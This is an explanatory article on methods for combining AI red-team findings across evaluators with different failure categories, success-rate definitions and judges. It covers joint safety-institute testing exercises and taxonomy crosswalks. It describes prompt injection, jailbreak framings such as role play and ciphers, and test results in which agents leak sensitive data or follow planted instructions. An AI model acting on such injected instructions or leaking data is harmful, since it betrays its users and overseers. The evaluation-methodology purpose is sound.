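# Combining red-team findings from evaluators who use different failure categories

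## What a red-team report contains and why two reports do not simply add up

AI red teaming means deliberately attacking an AI system to find out how it fails. A red teamer may try to talk a chatbot into explaining how to make a poison, or may plant an instruction in a web page in the hope that an AI agent will read and obey it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming* defines it as a "structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system", often carried out with developers and under controlled conditions. A 2023 US executive order used the same wording and, in a passage quoted in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025), included harmful or discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behaviour and risks of misuse among the flaws. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), Majumdar,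 Pendleton and Gupta recount how the practice began in the military and spread to cybersecurity and then to AI. They object that what started as an exercise in critical thinking has narrowed to a hunt for flaws in individual models.

An *evaluator* is the team that carries out a red-team evaluation, and a developer often has several. *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes tests by two outside groups. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran its tests with internet access on and OpenAI's cyber classifiers off. The security firm Irregular ran hacking puzzles in a set-up that was supposed to have no internet access. Evaluators also use their own prompts, success criteria and failure categories, and whoever receives the reports has to work out what they show together. Little published work on AI addresses that problem directly. Most of the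 available methods come from statistics, software testing and usability research, where researchers have worked for longer on combining the findings of independent inspectors.

### The parts of a report

A red-team report covers a target system in particular settings, and those settings can greatly affect the results. They include the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message), the degree of randomness in the model's answers, the tools it can use and any filters around it. A VentureBeat article on Anthropic's safety report for its model Claude Opus 4.6 gives results for prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material that the model reads. In a constrained coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. In a graphical interface, with extended thinking on and safeguards off, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success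 rate rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt.

An attack goal is what the evaluator wants the system to do, such as help build a phishing website (an example from *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025). An attack is one concrete way of pursuing that goal, such as asking directly, framing the request as role play, or writing it in a cipher. Some evaluators try each goal once and others keep trying, so a report should include the number of attempts. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an attack success rate for Claude Opus 5 of 0.2% on one attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts.

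The *judge* is the person, rule or model that decides whether an attack succeeded. (Some papers call the judge the evaluator.) A crude rule might count an attack as successful whenever the answer contains no refusal phrase, while a model might follow a page of criteria. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) compared eight judges from the research literature on the same 520 answers, all produced by one attack on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The strictest judge counted 1.9% of the answers as successes, the most lenient counted 7.7%, and a human annotator counted 5.0%.

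A *taxonomy* is an evaluator's list of failure categories, with their definitions. Of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 53 used an existing taxonomy, 4 proposed one and 19 had none. The 53 may still use different categories, since there are many existing taxonomies to choose from. Red teamers also don't always keep to the list. *Organization Matters* (2025), a qualitative study of red teaming in organisations, describes practitioners who rely on their knowledge of defences and users when the categories don't cover a case, and who find that a fixed list can become a script to follow.

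A *finding* is one recorded case in which the system did what the evaluator was testing for. In the *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) framework, each finding has a title, evidence, a risk type, a severity, a suggested remedy and the conversation turns that establish it. A *failure mode* is an underlying way of failing that several findings may share. If ten prompts each obtain a home address, and in each the sender claims to be a system administrator, the evaluator has ten findings and probably one failure mode. This is only probable because someone has to judge whether the claim of authority caused the failure in all ten cases.

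The last item is the *attack success rate* (ASR), the share of attacks, or of attack goals, that the judge counts as successful. Both definitions appear in the literature. Wan and colleagues define ASR as a share of attempts, but Chouldechova and colleagues point out that published figures often give the share of goals reached, where one success among many tries may be enough to count the goal.

Evaluators differ in how much of this they publish. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, asks for most of it, including how the testers drew out the model's abilities, who graded the answers, what instructions the graders followed, and how uncertain the score is. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC registered a project on red teaming in April 2025, whose listed scope includes documenting and reporting findings. In the jailbreaking studies that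 Chouldechova and colleagues examined, the definition of ASR was frequently ambiguous, and the released code often left out the ASR computation.

### A list of failures and a rate

A red-team report can contain a list of failures, a success rate for attacks, or both. The list shows a developer what to repair. One case that others can reproduce is enough to add a failure to it; Chouldechova and colleagues call red teaming a kind of "existence proof". A rate is a claim about how often attacks of some kind succeed, and it requires more support: a stated population of attacks, a sample from that population and a judge whose errors are known.

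*Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026), an account of preparing the model Astra for release, gives an example of both. It reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. It also describes regression testing, in which testers rerun known jailbreaks to check that the repairs hold. Testers need the jailbreaks themselves for this, rather than a rate.

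An evaluator who wants a long list of weaknesses should record each weakness and then look for others, while one who wants a failure rate should keep to the sampling plan even when it turns up the same weakness forty times. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) uses measures suited to a list, including the number of unique, validated vulnerabilities found per unit of time, the number of threat categories in which the search finds something, and the share of vulnerabilities that reappear in a repeat trial.

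### An invented example with three evaluators

In this invented example, three evaluators, A, B and C, test one model. A and B make single attempts. C pursues 100 goals, makes up to ten tries at each, and counts a goal as a success if any try works.

| Evaluator | Tests | Successes | Rate | Successes by the evaluator's own categories | Distinct failures after removal of repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
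| A | 400 single attempts | 12 | 3% | 8 "data leakage", 4 "harmful advice" | 10 |
| B | 200 single attempts | 30 | 15% | 18 "privacy", 12 "fraud" | 15 |
| C | 100 goals, up to ten tries each | 45 | 45% | 20 "unsafe disclosure", 25 "social engineering" | no count |

Five of A's distinct failures appear to match five of B's. If all five matches are real, A and B together found 20 distinct failures. Each mistaken match raises that total by one, up to 25.

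Adding the reports together gives 87 successes in 700 tests, or 12.4%, but this total mixes 600 attempts with 100 goals. If C stopped work on a goal at the first success, its 55 failed goals took 550 attempts and its 45 successful ones took between 45 and 450, so C made between 595 and 1,000 attempts. Counting attempts throughout gives 87 successes in 1,195 to 1,600 attempts, or 5.4% to 7.3%. Even this rate depends on how many attempts each evaluator made. If A had made 4,000 attempts with the same 3% success rate, the original sum would have been 195 successes in 4,300 tests, or 4.5%, even though neither the model nor any evaluator's success rate had changed.

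Averaging the three rates gives 21% and keeps the evaluator with the most attempts from dominating the result. But C's 45% is a chance per goal and the other two rates are chances per attempt, so the average is neither, and it doesn't give the chance of success for any attacker, user or set of prompts in the example. It would also be lower if C had allowed itself fewer tries per goal and succeeded on fewer goals as a result.

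### What the totals leave open

Behind both figures lie three unknowns: which categories correspond, whether the rates share a unit, and what nobody tested.

Judging by their names, "data leakage", "privacy" and "unsafe disclosure" might all mean that the model revealed personal information, in which case 46 of the 87 successes belong together. But "unsafe disclosure" could just as well mean that the model gave out dangerous instructions. Then C's 20 cases are closer to A's "harmful advice", and the privacy total drops to 26. B's "fraud" and C's "social engineering" are harder to match, because fraud is an aim and social engineering (manipulating people into giving something up) is a technique, so one scam email can be both. The written definitions would settle some of these questions, but the rest require reading the findings.

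Two rates with the same denominator may still not be comparable. A and B both count single attempts, yet B's rate is five times A's. B may have more skilled attackers, easier goals or a judge that counts more attempts as successes, and the percentages alone don't show which. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that attack success rates are often not comparable for such reasons. The gap can be far wider than fivefold even with one developer and one model. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed against about 0.05% of direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the model's instructions, and 3.77% of indirect ones, in which the instructions arrive through a tool.

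The hardest gap to notice in a report is what nobody tested. A lists no fraud, perhaps because A never tried to elicit it, because the attempts failed, or because A filed the cases under "harmful advice". Only failed attempts would count in the model's favour. Success rates by category are also unreliable, because A reports 400 attempts in total but not how many targeted leakage. Eight leakage successes would be a 2% success rate if all 400 attempts had targeted leakage, but 20% if only 40 had.

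Evaluators look for different failures, often because their instructions differ. In *STAR* (2024), Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues used statistical methods to group dialogues from three red-team exercises into twenty clusters by meaning, with a little under 4,000 dialogues from each exercise. A cluster about account passwords and security held 476 dialogues from the public exercise at the DEF CON hacker convention, 10 from the STAR exercise and 9 from Anthropic's. A cluster about gender and race bias held 1,013 from STAR, 140 from Anthropic and 45 from DEF CON. The STAR instructions had asked for attacks on demographic groups, so its high count was expected, but someone reading only the DEF CON dialogues would have found little evidence about bias. Feffer, Qian and colleagues reviewed 228 exercises and methods and found that the instructions differed on thirteen dimensions, including length,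 examples and definitions of harm. They conclude in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) that what an exercise covers is largely a design decision, and that an exercise cannot certify the absence of harms its instructions did not ask evaluators to look for. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also warns against treating an absence of identified risks as evidence of low risk.

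Testing and finding no failures is more informative than not testing, but how much more depends on how rare the failure is. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), Kaur, who works at a security vendor's research lab, considers 520 independent prompts that produce no failures. Suppose the true failure rate is either 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 2,000. The result is (0.999/0.9995)^520, or 0.77, times as probable under the higher rate as under the lower, which is weak evidence because a ratio of 1 would be no evidence. If the possible rates are instead 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, the same result favours the lower rate by a factor of nearly 14. So the absence of fraud from A's report could be useful evidence if A tested for it often enough and fraud is a common failure, but the report would have to give the number of tries. A technique called capture-recapture can also use the overlap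 between A's and B's lists to estimate what both missed, but only for failures that their searches could have reached.

### Four approaches

Four ways of combining such reports are on offer, and each deals with some of the unknowns better than others.

- Evaluators can all run a common test with the same prompts and the same judge, which is the course of the public benchmarks HarmBench and StrongREJECT and, in the form of an international standard for benchmarking and red teaming, of Singapore, as SmartCitiesWorld reports in its article on the proposal.
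- They can keep their own tests and translate one category list into another with a crosswalk, a table of how the categories relate, which suits organisations that already file findings under a published taxonomy, as *Securing the AI Agent* does for AI agents.
- A statistician can infer the shared categories from the findings and their labels, an approach that appeals mainly to researchers with large sets of data and has a forerunner in the clusters of Weidinger and colleagues.
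- The evaluators can merge their findings into one list of distinct failures and leave each rate with the team that measured it, which is closest to the habits of cybersecurity, whose rules of engagement and coordinated disclosure *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) recommends to AI red teams.

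## Running a common test at every site

If the trouble comes from evaluators making different choices, the most direct remedy is for them to agree on the prompts, categories and judging rules before anyone has results, so that they have nothing to match afterwards. Suppose that A, B and C from the invented example had each sent the model the same 500 prompts once, with 100 prompts in each of five categories, and had scored the answers with the same judge. "Privacy" would then mean the same 100 prompts in all three reports, and no successes under "fraud" would mean none in 100 tries. If A still found a success rate of 3% and B found 15%, neither the red teamers' skill nor the choice of goals could explain the gap, and the two teams could compare the model's answers to the same prompt to look for the cause.

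Makers of standard benchmarks and several governments take this approach. MLCommons, an industry consortium, publishes AILuminate, a set of prompts in fixed harm categories with written rules for what counts as an acceptable answer. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), formed in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, joins public bodies from nine countries and the European Union. If institutes agree on methods, their evaluations should be easier to compare, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

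The Network's guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (NAAIMES, 2026), recommends that evaluators always use the same criteria and graders when they want to compare outputs. It allows prompts and settings to vary when the aim is to learn what a model can do at its best, since a prompt that works well for one model may work badly for another. The guidance explicitly excludes red teaming, so applying it here extends it beyond its stated scope.

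### Three joint exercises

The Network's first exercise, a pilot in October and November 2024, used ability tests with answer keys, which are much easier to standardise than red teaming. The US, UK and Singapore institutes all ran Meta's open model Llama-3.1 405B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. All three put eight worked examples in the prompt and asked for step-by-step reasoning, and the US and Singapore used the same eight examples. Their scores still differed by more than five percentage points. The teams shared code and logs and traced the gap to limits on output length and to how the scoring software extracted the answer from the text (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). Singapore's score then rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, against 96.4% for the US and 94.8% for the UK.

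On SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer, the teams' scores differed even though nobody had made a mistake. The UK and Singapore gave the model basic instructions and got scores of 73.3 and 77.5 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. The US asked for step-by-step reasoning, spent longer improving its prompt, and got 82.7. The Network's first finding from the pilot was that small methodological differences can have a large impact, which suggests that a shared set of questions is not enough. But the pilot also supports using a common test, because the teams could find the GSM8K fault only by comparing answers to the same questions. If each team had used different questions, the 89.9% score would have appeared to reflect the model's ability.

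The second exercise, from early 2025, came closer to red teaming. The full report, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), describes a test of safeguards in ten languages. The test used 400 prompts from AILuminate (100 each on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime), 48 from a Japanese dataset on private and sensitive information, and 251 from a Meta dataset of prompt injections and jailbreaks. The institutes produced over 6,000 new translations. Singapore ran two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in all ten languages, while Australia and Japan repeated the Mandarin and Japanese tests in their own computing environments. A third model judged the answers, then human annotators at the institutes judged them again, and the human verdict took precedence.

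The mean share of acceptable answers was 85.1% for one model and 73.7% for the other (the report doesn't identify which is which). In six of the ten languages, the model judge disagreed with the humans in more than 5% of cases, most often in Japanese (18.9%) and Telugu (15.0%). The most common disagreement was over answers that opened with a warning and then supplied the harmful content, which the judge rated acceptable. Each institute provided the human annotations for its own languages, so a difference between two languages may partly be a difference between two teams of annotators. Vij and colleagues attribute over 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in the answers, which leaves up to a fifth with other causes. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), a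 shorter account of the exercise, notes that some subjectivity remained despite detailed annotation guides.

That account also covers cybersecurity tests. The UK ran Mistral Large ten times on each of 40 hacking tasks in English and Korean, and ten times on each prompt in a French set of 13,000. The institutes had agreed on the prompting strategy at the start and used the same software framework, Inspect. The Network found that this saved review time compared with the pilot.

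The Network's third exercise, published in July 2025, tested AI agents, which are models that plan and use tools. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) reports 156 tasks and 132 simulated tools in each of nine languages, covering fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Most tasks came from public benchmarks, and Kenya wrote ten new ones on fraud. Singapore ran the main test with two agents and two model judges, and annotators at the institutes reviewed the results. An agent passed by refusing a malicious task or by ignoring a malicious instruction planted in a file. If a task was harmless but easy to handle unsafely, the agent had to finish it without causing harm or ask for clarification.

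The larger agent's pass rates ranged from about 33% to 57% across languages, with a mean of 46%, and the smaller agent's from 14% to 35%, with a mean of 23%. One model judge disagreed with the human annotators on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports averages of about 23% and 28%. These averages are as large as the smaller agent's mean pass rate, so a site that relied only on a model judge could have reported a very different pass rate. The judges were usually more lenient than the humans, though both were stricter for Mandarin.

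A shared scoring rule can also introduce the same error at every site. Under the rule in this exercise, an agent could fail a harmless task because it couldn't operate the tools, and execution failures affected about 30% of the harmless tasks in English. A low pass rate therefore combines execution failures with unsafe conduct. If ten institutes had applied the rule and obtained identical rates, their agreement would not have revealed the problem.

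In the cybersecurity strand, the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office first ran a shared baseline on two sets of hacking tasks, with the same degree of randomness, ten attempts per task and the same limit on output. They then divided up the experiments and mostly changed one setting at a time. The choice of task set affected success most. Rewording the agent's instructions or removing one tool made no significant difference. This qualifies the pilot's lesson, because some small differences matter a great deal and others hardly at all, and evaluators need a baseline to tell which are which. More randomness lowered one model's success but did not affect the other's, though the sources disagree on which model was affected. Seah and colleagues name Model E, while UK AISI names Model F.

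### The same scenarios in Korea and Singapore

A bilateral exercise shows most clearly how far two sites can differ on shared material. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) reports on 11 scenarios of routine office and customer-service work, such as handling refunds or enrolling a new employee, in which an agent needs sensitive data and might disclose it by accident. Each institute ran every scenario ten times with each of three agents, for 660 runs in total. A model judge checked each task against 5 to 15 yes-or-no conditions for correctness and safety, worded as factually as possible ("No API keys were disclosed in any email").

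| Agent | Fully safe runs, Singapore / Korea | Safety conditions met, Singapore / Korea | Safety conditions that never came into play, Singapore / Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 57% / 35% | 84% / 79% | 4.5% / 16.4% |
| B | 36% / 14% | 70% / 60% | 12.1% / 18.3% |
| C | 14% / 3% | 64% / 60% | 26.0% / 82.0% |

Both sites rank the three agents in the same order, so either site's results would lead to the same choice among them. But their estimates of how often agent A handles data safely differ, at 57% and 35%. Singapore AISI attributes the gap to differences in the set-up and in the scaffolding, the software that feeds the agent its messages and tools. The two teams had knowingly accepted some of these differences, including variations in prompts and servers. The judge is a less likely cause, because human reviewers who checked a 10% sample disagreed with its safety verdicts 18% of the time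 at both sites.

The size of the gap between sites also depends on how the results are summarized. The sites differ by 4 to 10 points in the share of individual conditions met, but for agents A and B they differ by about 22 points in the share of fully safe runs, because a single broken condition keeps a run from counting as fully safe. The last column is a reason not to read the middle one too generously. An agent that never manages to write the email cannot leak anything in it, and in Korea 82% of agent C's safety conditions never applied for reasons of this kind.

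### Fixed assignments and free attacks

All of these exercises fixed the tasks. The STAR method of Weidinger and colleagues fixes the assignment and leaves the attack to the red teamer. A program fills in a template with random values for up to five parameters:

- the rule that the model should be brought to break, from a written safety policy
- how adversarial to be (low, medium or high)
- a use case to imitate, such as searching for information
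- a topic, which the red teamer chooses before starting
- for hate speech and stereotypes, the demographic group to target

The red teamer then conducts the conversation freely and decides when to end it. In January 2024, 225 people produced 8,360 dialogues in this way. Two annotators rated whether a rule was broken in each dialogue, using a four-point scale from definitely broken to definitely kept, and gave their reasons. If their ratings differed by two or more steps, a third person read the dialogue and both sets of reasons, then added a rating.

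Two evaluators who use the same template can compare their results rule by rule, because each result is labeled with its assigned rule. Suppose that for both teams, 10% of attacks on the hate speech rule succeed and 50% of attacks on the medical rule do. If one team devotes 80% of its dialogues to hate speech and the other devotes 80% to medicine, with the rest going to the other rule, they will report overall success rates of 18% and 42%. Anyone who has the assignments can weight the two rules equally and get 30% for both teams.

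Weidinger and colleagues claim only that the comparison is more reliable when the parameters are more similar, since the template controls some of what varies in open-ended red teaming. They did not test this with two independent teams, which would still differ in their red teamers' skill and in their annotators. Even within STAR, agreement between raters was only 0.50 on Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Evaluators would also need many dialogues to get a reliable rate for every combination of parameters. Five rules at three levels of adversariality make 15 combinations, or 750 dialogues at 50 apiece, and ten demographic groups would raise that to 7,500. Specialists may also find it harder to use their expertise under such instructions. Weidinger and colleagues suggest that specialists treat the parameters as a starting point, but the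 comparison becomes weaker the further they stray from them.

### The costs of a fixed test

STAR's red teamers could at least note when the model broke some rule other than the assigned one. A fixed list of prompts gives evaluators much less chance of finding unexpected failures. The third exercise's 156 tasks covered only fraud and leaks. The need for a common judge can narrow a test further. NAAIMES cautions that automating grading can push evaluators to measure what a machine scores easily instead of what they wanted to measure.

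Fixed tests also become less useful over time. The Network acknowledged that GSM8K and SQuAD2.0 were probably saturated when it used them, with strong models all scoring near the top. Red-teaming tests probably face a worse problem, because a developer who has seen a jailbreak prompt can train the model to refuse it without fixing the underlying weakness. The datasets from the second exercise are public so that any institute can repeat the test, but this also allows developers to train on them.

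One way to keep developers from training their models on a common test is to keep it secret. Max Fenkell, head of policy at the data company Scale AI, argues in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* that governments need their own tests because models overfit to widely distributed ones. Scale AI, which builds such tests and so has an interest in the argument, withheld the data for its 600-question chemistry benchmark. The US standards institute NIST has also begun to score models on sequestered datasets that developers cannot train on, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*. But a secret test is harder for outsiders to check, and some prompts need checking. One prompt in the second exercise treated copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* as a copyright violation. The Canadian annotators of the Cantonese answers pointed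 out that the poem's copyright expired in Canada on 1 January 2016, so a helpful answer would be legal there.

The pilot and the Korea–Singapore test measured the third drawback. Differences in software, prompts and output limits can change the result by several points, or even by twenty, after evaluators have agreed on the questions.

### A small shared set beside free exploration

Despite these drawbacks, evaluators can keep part of the common test if each one works through a small set of shared items and spends most of its effort on its own exploration. Exam boards similarly put the same questions, known as anchor items, into different exam papers to place the scores on one scale. None of the exercises above combined a shared set with free red teaming, so the design that follows is based on NAAIMES's advice for automated tests and on ordinary statistical reasoning.

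What a shared item can calibrate depends on how much of the work it fixes.

- Finished transcripts, which every evaluator's judge scores, isolate the judges. If evaluators also label the transcripts under their own taxonomies, the double labels help to estimate which categories correspond.
- Fixed prompts, which each evaluator runs in its own set-up, isolate the settings, provided that one judge scores all the answers.
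- Fixed attack goals, with the same settings, the same judge and the same number of attempts, compare the red teamers themselves.

Suppose evaluators A and B, with their rates of 3% and 15%, both judge the same 100 transcripts. B counts 40 as successes, and A counts 20, all of them among B's 40. About half of B's successes would then count under A's rule, so B's 30 successes in 200 attempts become roughly 15, or 7.5%. Differences in judging therefore account for much of the fivefold gap between the two rates, and the remaining gap of two and a half times would come from differences in attackers, goals and settings. This correction is rough because 40 transcripts is a small sample. The true share could be anywhere from about 35% to 65%, which would put B's corrected rate between 5% and 10% before any allowance for chance in B's own 200 attempts. The correction also assumes that the 40 transcripts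 resemble the successes B found in its free exploration.

That assumption should guide the choice of items. The evaluators should draw transcripts from their own records and from every category in each taxonomy, because a set built from A's findings alone would reveal little about how B's judge scores fraud. The set should include plain refusals and harmless requests as well as successful attacks, so that it can reveal whether a judge counts too many successes. It should also include extra borderline answers, especially the warning followed by harmful content that misled the judges in the second exercise. Because these extra borderline answers will make the judges seem less accurate than they are on ordinary results, the evaluators should weight each type of answer by how often it occurs in those results.

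Difficulty matters most when choosing prompts, because a prompt that always succeeds or always fails cannot show a difference between sites. The number of prompts limits what a comparison of totals can detect. At a success rate of 20%, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points either way with 50 prompts, and still between 5 and 6 with 200. With only 50 prompts, a gap like the one in the pilot could easily be mistaken for chance. The evaluators should therefore also compare answers prompt by prompt and read the transcripts where they differ, which is how the three institutes found the fault in their testing.

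Evaluators should write down the settings, the number of attempts and the scoring rule before they start, and give each version of the set a number so that later readers know which one produced a result. They should not tune their prompts or judges on the items they will report; NAAIMES calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in drawing out a model's abilities, and recommends tuning on separate data. Items stay useful for longer if they are private, and replacing only a third of them each round would keep successive rounds comparable. Some items may be too dangerous to circulate freely. According to UK AISI's summary, Canada's institute favours openness about an evaluation's purpose and method but would withhold sensitive datasets and jailbreak details.

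Evaluators should report the shared results separately from the results of their own exploration. Adding 50 shared prompts to A's 400 attempts would raise or lower A's rate depending on how hard those prompts are. The shared set also can't calibrate findings about a weakness that none of its prompts test, such as vulnerability to a new kind of attack that only C's red teamers discovered.

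## Translating one list of failure categories into another

Evaluators can write a crosswalk between their taxonomies at any time, even for reports that are years old, whereas they have to agree on a common test before they start. Each evaluator also keeps its own taxonomy. A team that specialises in fraud can keep separating investment scams from fake invoices while another team files both under one heading, as long as somebody works out how the headings relate. *AI Risk Atlas* (Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that organisations that have already sorted their systems and tests under one taxonomy may struggle to adopt another unless somebody has linked the two.

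A crosswalk also shows readers the judgments behind a combined total. Each judgment about which categories belong together is a row in a table, so a reader who thinks that B's "fraud" has nothing to do with A's "data leakage" can change that row and recalculate the total.

### Building a crosswalk

Translating between lists starts with the definitions, because names can mislead. The hallucination entry in IBM's AI Risk Atlas, a taxonomy of AI risks, lists two related risks from other taxonomies. NIST's "confabulation" is another word for hallucination. "Overreliance", from a top-ten list of security risks in language model applications published by the non-profit OWASP, is something users do, and they can rely too much on a model that seldom hallucinates. A combined count can therefore merge hallucination with confabulation but not with overreliance.

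The next step is to propose links between the two lists. AILuminate, the MLCommons benchmark, has 12 hazard categories (Ghosh, Frase and colleagues, 2025, *AILuminate*). IBM's atlas has 67 risks in the worked example in IBM's *Preparing taxonomy mappings*, so a full comparison covers 804 pairs. A person can check these by hand. Software can also propose links by comparing embeddings, numerical representations of text that place similar meanings close together, or by asking a language model whether two risks might be related. IBM labels the automatic methods experimental.

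People then review the proposals, a step IBM calls "essential human verification". They have to supply information the software usually can't, such as which of two categories contains the other. A similarity score is typically the same in both directions, so it doesn't show this. Reviewers don't always agree, so it helps to have more than one.

The last step is to record each link with its relation and its justification. IBM uses a format called SSSOM, which Matentzoglu, Balhoff and colleagues developed mainly for biological and medical databases (*A Simple Standard for Sharing Ontological Mappings (SSSOM)*, 2022). In their experience, many crosswalks were two-column tables that didn't show whether two terms were equivalent or merely related. An SSSOM row lists a first category, a second category and the relation between them. IBM's *AI Atlas Nexus Quickstart* prints records with all five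 main relations.

| Relation | Meaning | First category | Second category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Interchangeable in a wide range of searches, with high confidence | IBM, "impact on the environment" | NIST, "environmental impacts" |
| Close | Similar enough to be interchangeable in some searches | IBM, "toxic output" | NIST, "dangerous, violent, or hateful content" |
| Broader | The second category is broader than the first | IBM, "evasion attack" | NIST, "information security" |
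| Narrower | The second category is narrower than the first | NIST, "dangerous, violent, or hateful content" | IBM, "harmful code generation" |
| Related | Associated in some unspecified way | AILuminate, "violent crimes" | IBM, "toxic output" |

Because the records are public, anyone can dispute them. The "narrower" link is open to doubt, since harmful code need not be violent or hateful. The same records link AILuminate's "violent crimes" to OWASP's "sensitive information disclosure", which is hard to explain from the names. They also mark AILuminate's "hate" as both close to and merely related to the same NIST category. A second reviewer should catch problems like these, since a reader of the finished total would never see them.

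SSSOM has fields for a link's author, reviewer and date, and for the versions of both taxonomies. Under the current rules, in Mapping Commons' *The SSSOM data model*, every link must have a justification, such as manual review or a text match. The version fields are easy to neglect. IBM's hallucination entry cites version 1.1 of the OWASP list, in which item LLM09 is overreliance. *Hazard reference*, part of the software company Akka's documentation, lists LLM09 as misinformation. If a crosswalk recorded only the item number, it would appear to link hallucination to misinformation instead of overreliance after OWASP revised its list.

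A missing row is also ambiguous, because reviewers may have considered the pair and rejected it, or may never have looked at it. Matentzoglu and colleagues therefore want crosswalks to record rejections. In SSSOM, a row can record that two categories do not have a given relation, and the value "NoTermFound" marks a category with no counterpart in the other taxonomy.

Evaluators should also decide which categories to link before they see the results. If they already know that B had 12 fraud successes when they decide whether "fraud" overlaps "data leakage", they know how their decision will change B's leakage rate. Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) did this in *DANGERLENS*, a study of what language models represent internally when they refuse harmful requests. They mapped the categories of several safety benchmarks to eight types of hazard before they inspected any model outputs.

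### Chains of links

Comparing ten taxonomies directly takes 45 crosswalks, one for each pair. Linking each to a separate central taxonomy takes only ten, and evaluators can then translate one list into another through the central one. Whether this translation works depends on how the categories are related. If A's category lies inside a central category, which in turn lies inside B's, then A's lies inside B's. But if A's and B's categories both lie inside the central one, they may share no cases, just as no cat is a dog although both are animals.

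Matentzoglu and colleagues describe a European service that looks up links between biological terms. A search from "free limb" finds one match, "limb", at the first step and nine more at the second. Seven of those nine look fine, but the others are an obsolete term and "extremities", which usually means hands or feet. The service hadn't stored which links were exact and which were only related, so it couldn't filter out the bad matches.

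Carelessly chaining the links in IBM's records would produce worse results. The records link eight AILuminate hazards to one category of the MIT AI Risk Repository, "exposure to toxic content", and label all eight links only "related". Following one link into that category and another back out connects intellectual property to child sexual exploitation.

### Fifteen hazards and three risks

A many-to-one crosswalk can be simple to apply and still lose most of what a reader needs. Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, rewrote AILuminate prompts in literary and philosophical styles and tried them on 31 models. They split AILuminate's "specialized advice" into four kinds, which turns the 12 hazards into 15, and then sorted the 15 under three systemic risks from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI:

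- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk received one hazard, indiscriminate weapons.
- Cyber offence received two, privacy violations and intellectual property violations.
- Harmful manipulation received the other twelve, including violent crimes, self-harm, hate, defamation, pornographic content and bad financial advice.

The hazard-by-hazard results show what disappears. These are success rates on the rewritten prompts for a model from Meta and one from ByteDance.

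| Category | Llama 4 Scout | Seed 2.0 Lite |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation (all twelve hazards) | 59.8% | 60.9% |
| Violent crimes | 80.4% | 55.6% |
| Child sexual exploitation | 55.3% | 31.7% |
| Financial advice | 51.1% | 67.6% |
| Legal advice | 46.3% | 66.7% |

The two models look almost equal on harmful manipulation. But the Meta model failed far more often than the ByteDance model on violent crime and child sexual exploitation, and the ByteDance model failed far more often on financial and legal advice. Nobody can recover these differences from the merged rates, because many combinations of twelve rates have the same average.

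The new headings may also make readers think of tests that nobody ran. A reader who sees a rate for "cyber offence" will probably think of hacking, but the rate comes entirely from prompts about privacy and intellectual property. Likewise, a model that explains how to commit a violent crime has failed seriously without manipulating anyone. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026), which compares AI governance rules, similarly argues that most crosswalks link individual requirements and overlook differences in legal status, in whom the rules govern and in what counts as a risk, so a mapping can fail without anyone noticing. Here, AILuminate's hazards describe what is wrong with an answer, while the code's risks describe dangers to society.

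A different problem arises when one category maps to several. Akka's crosswalk maps AILuminate's "privacy" category to two OWASP risks, sensitive information disclosure and system prompt leakage. If an evaluator with ten privacy findings enters all ten under both risks, the total becomes twenty. The crosswalk doesn't show how to divide the ten findings between the two risks, and either could account for any number of them, from zero to ten.

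### Merging many lists into a new one

Someone can also build a new taxonomy from all the evaluators' lists instead of choosing one list as the target. The MIT AI Risk Repository is the largest AI risk taxonomy built this way. Its first version, from 2024, drew on 777 risk statements from 43 frameworks, according to *Who Sees the Risk?* (2025). *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026) gives the current figures as 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks.

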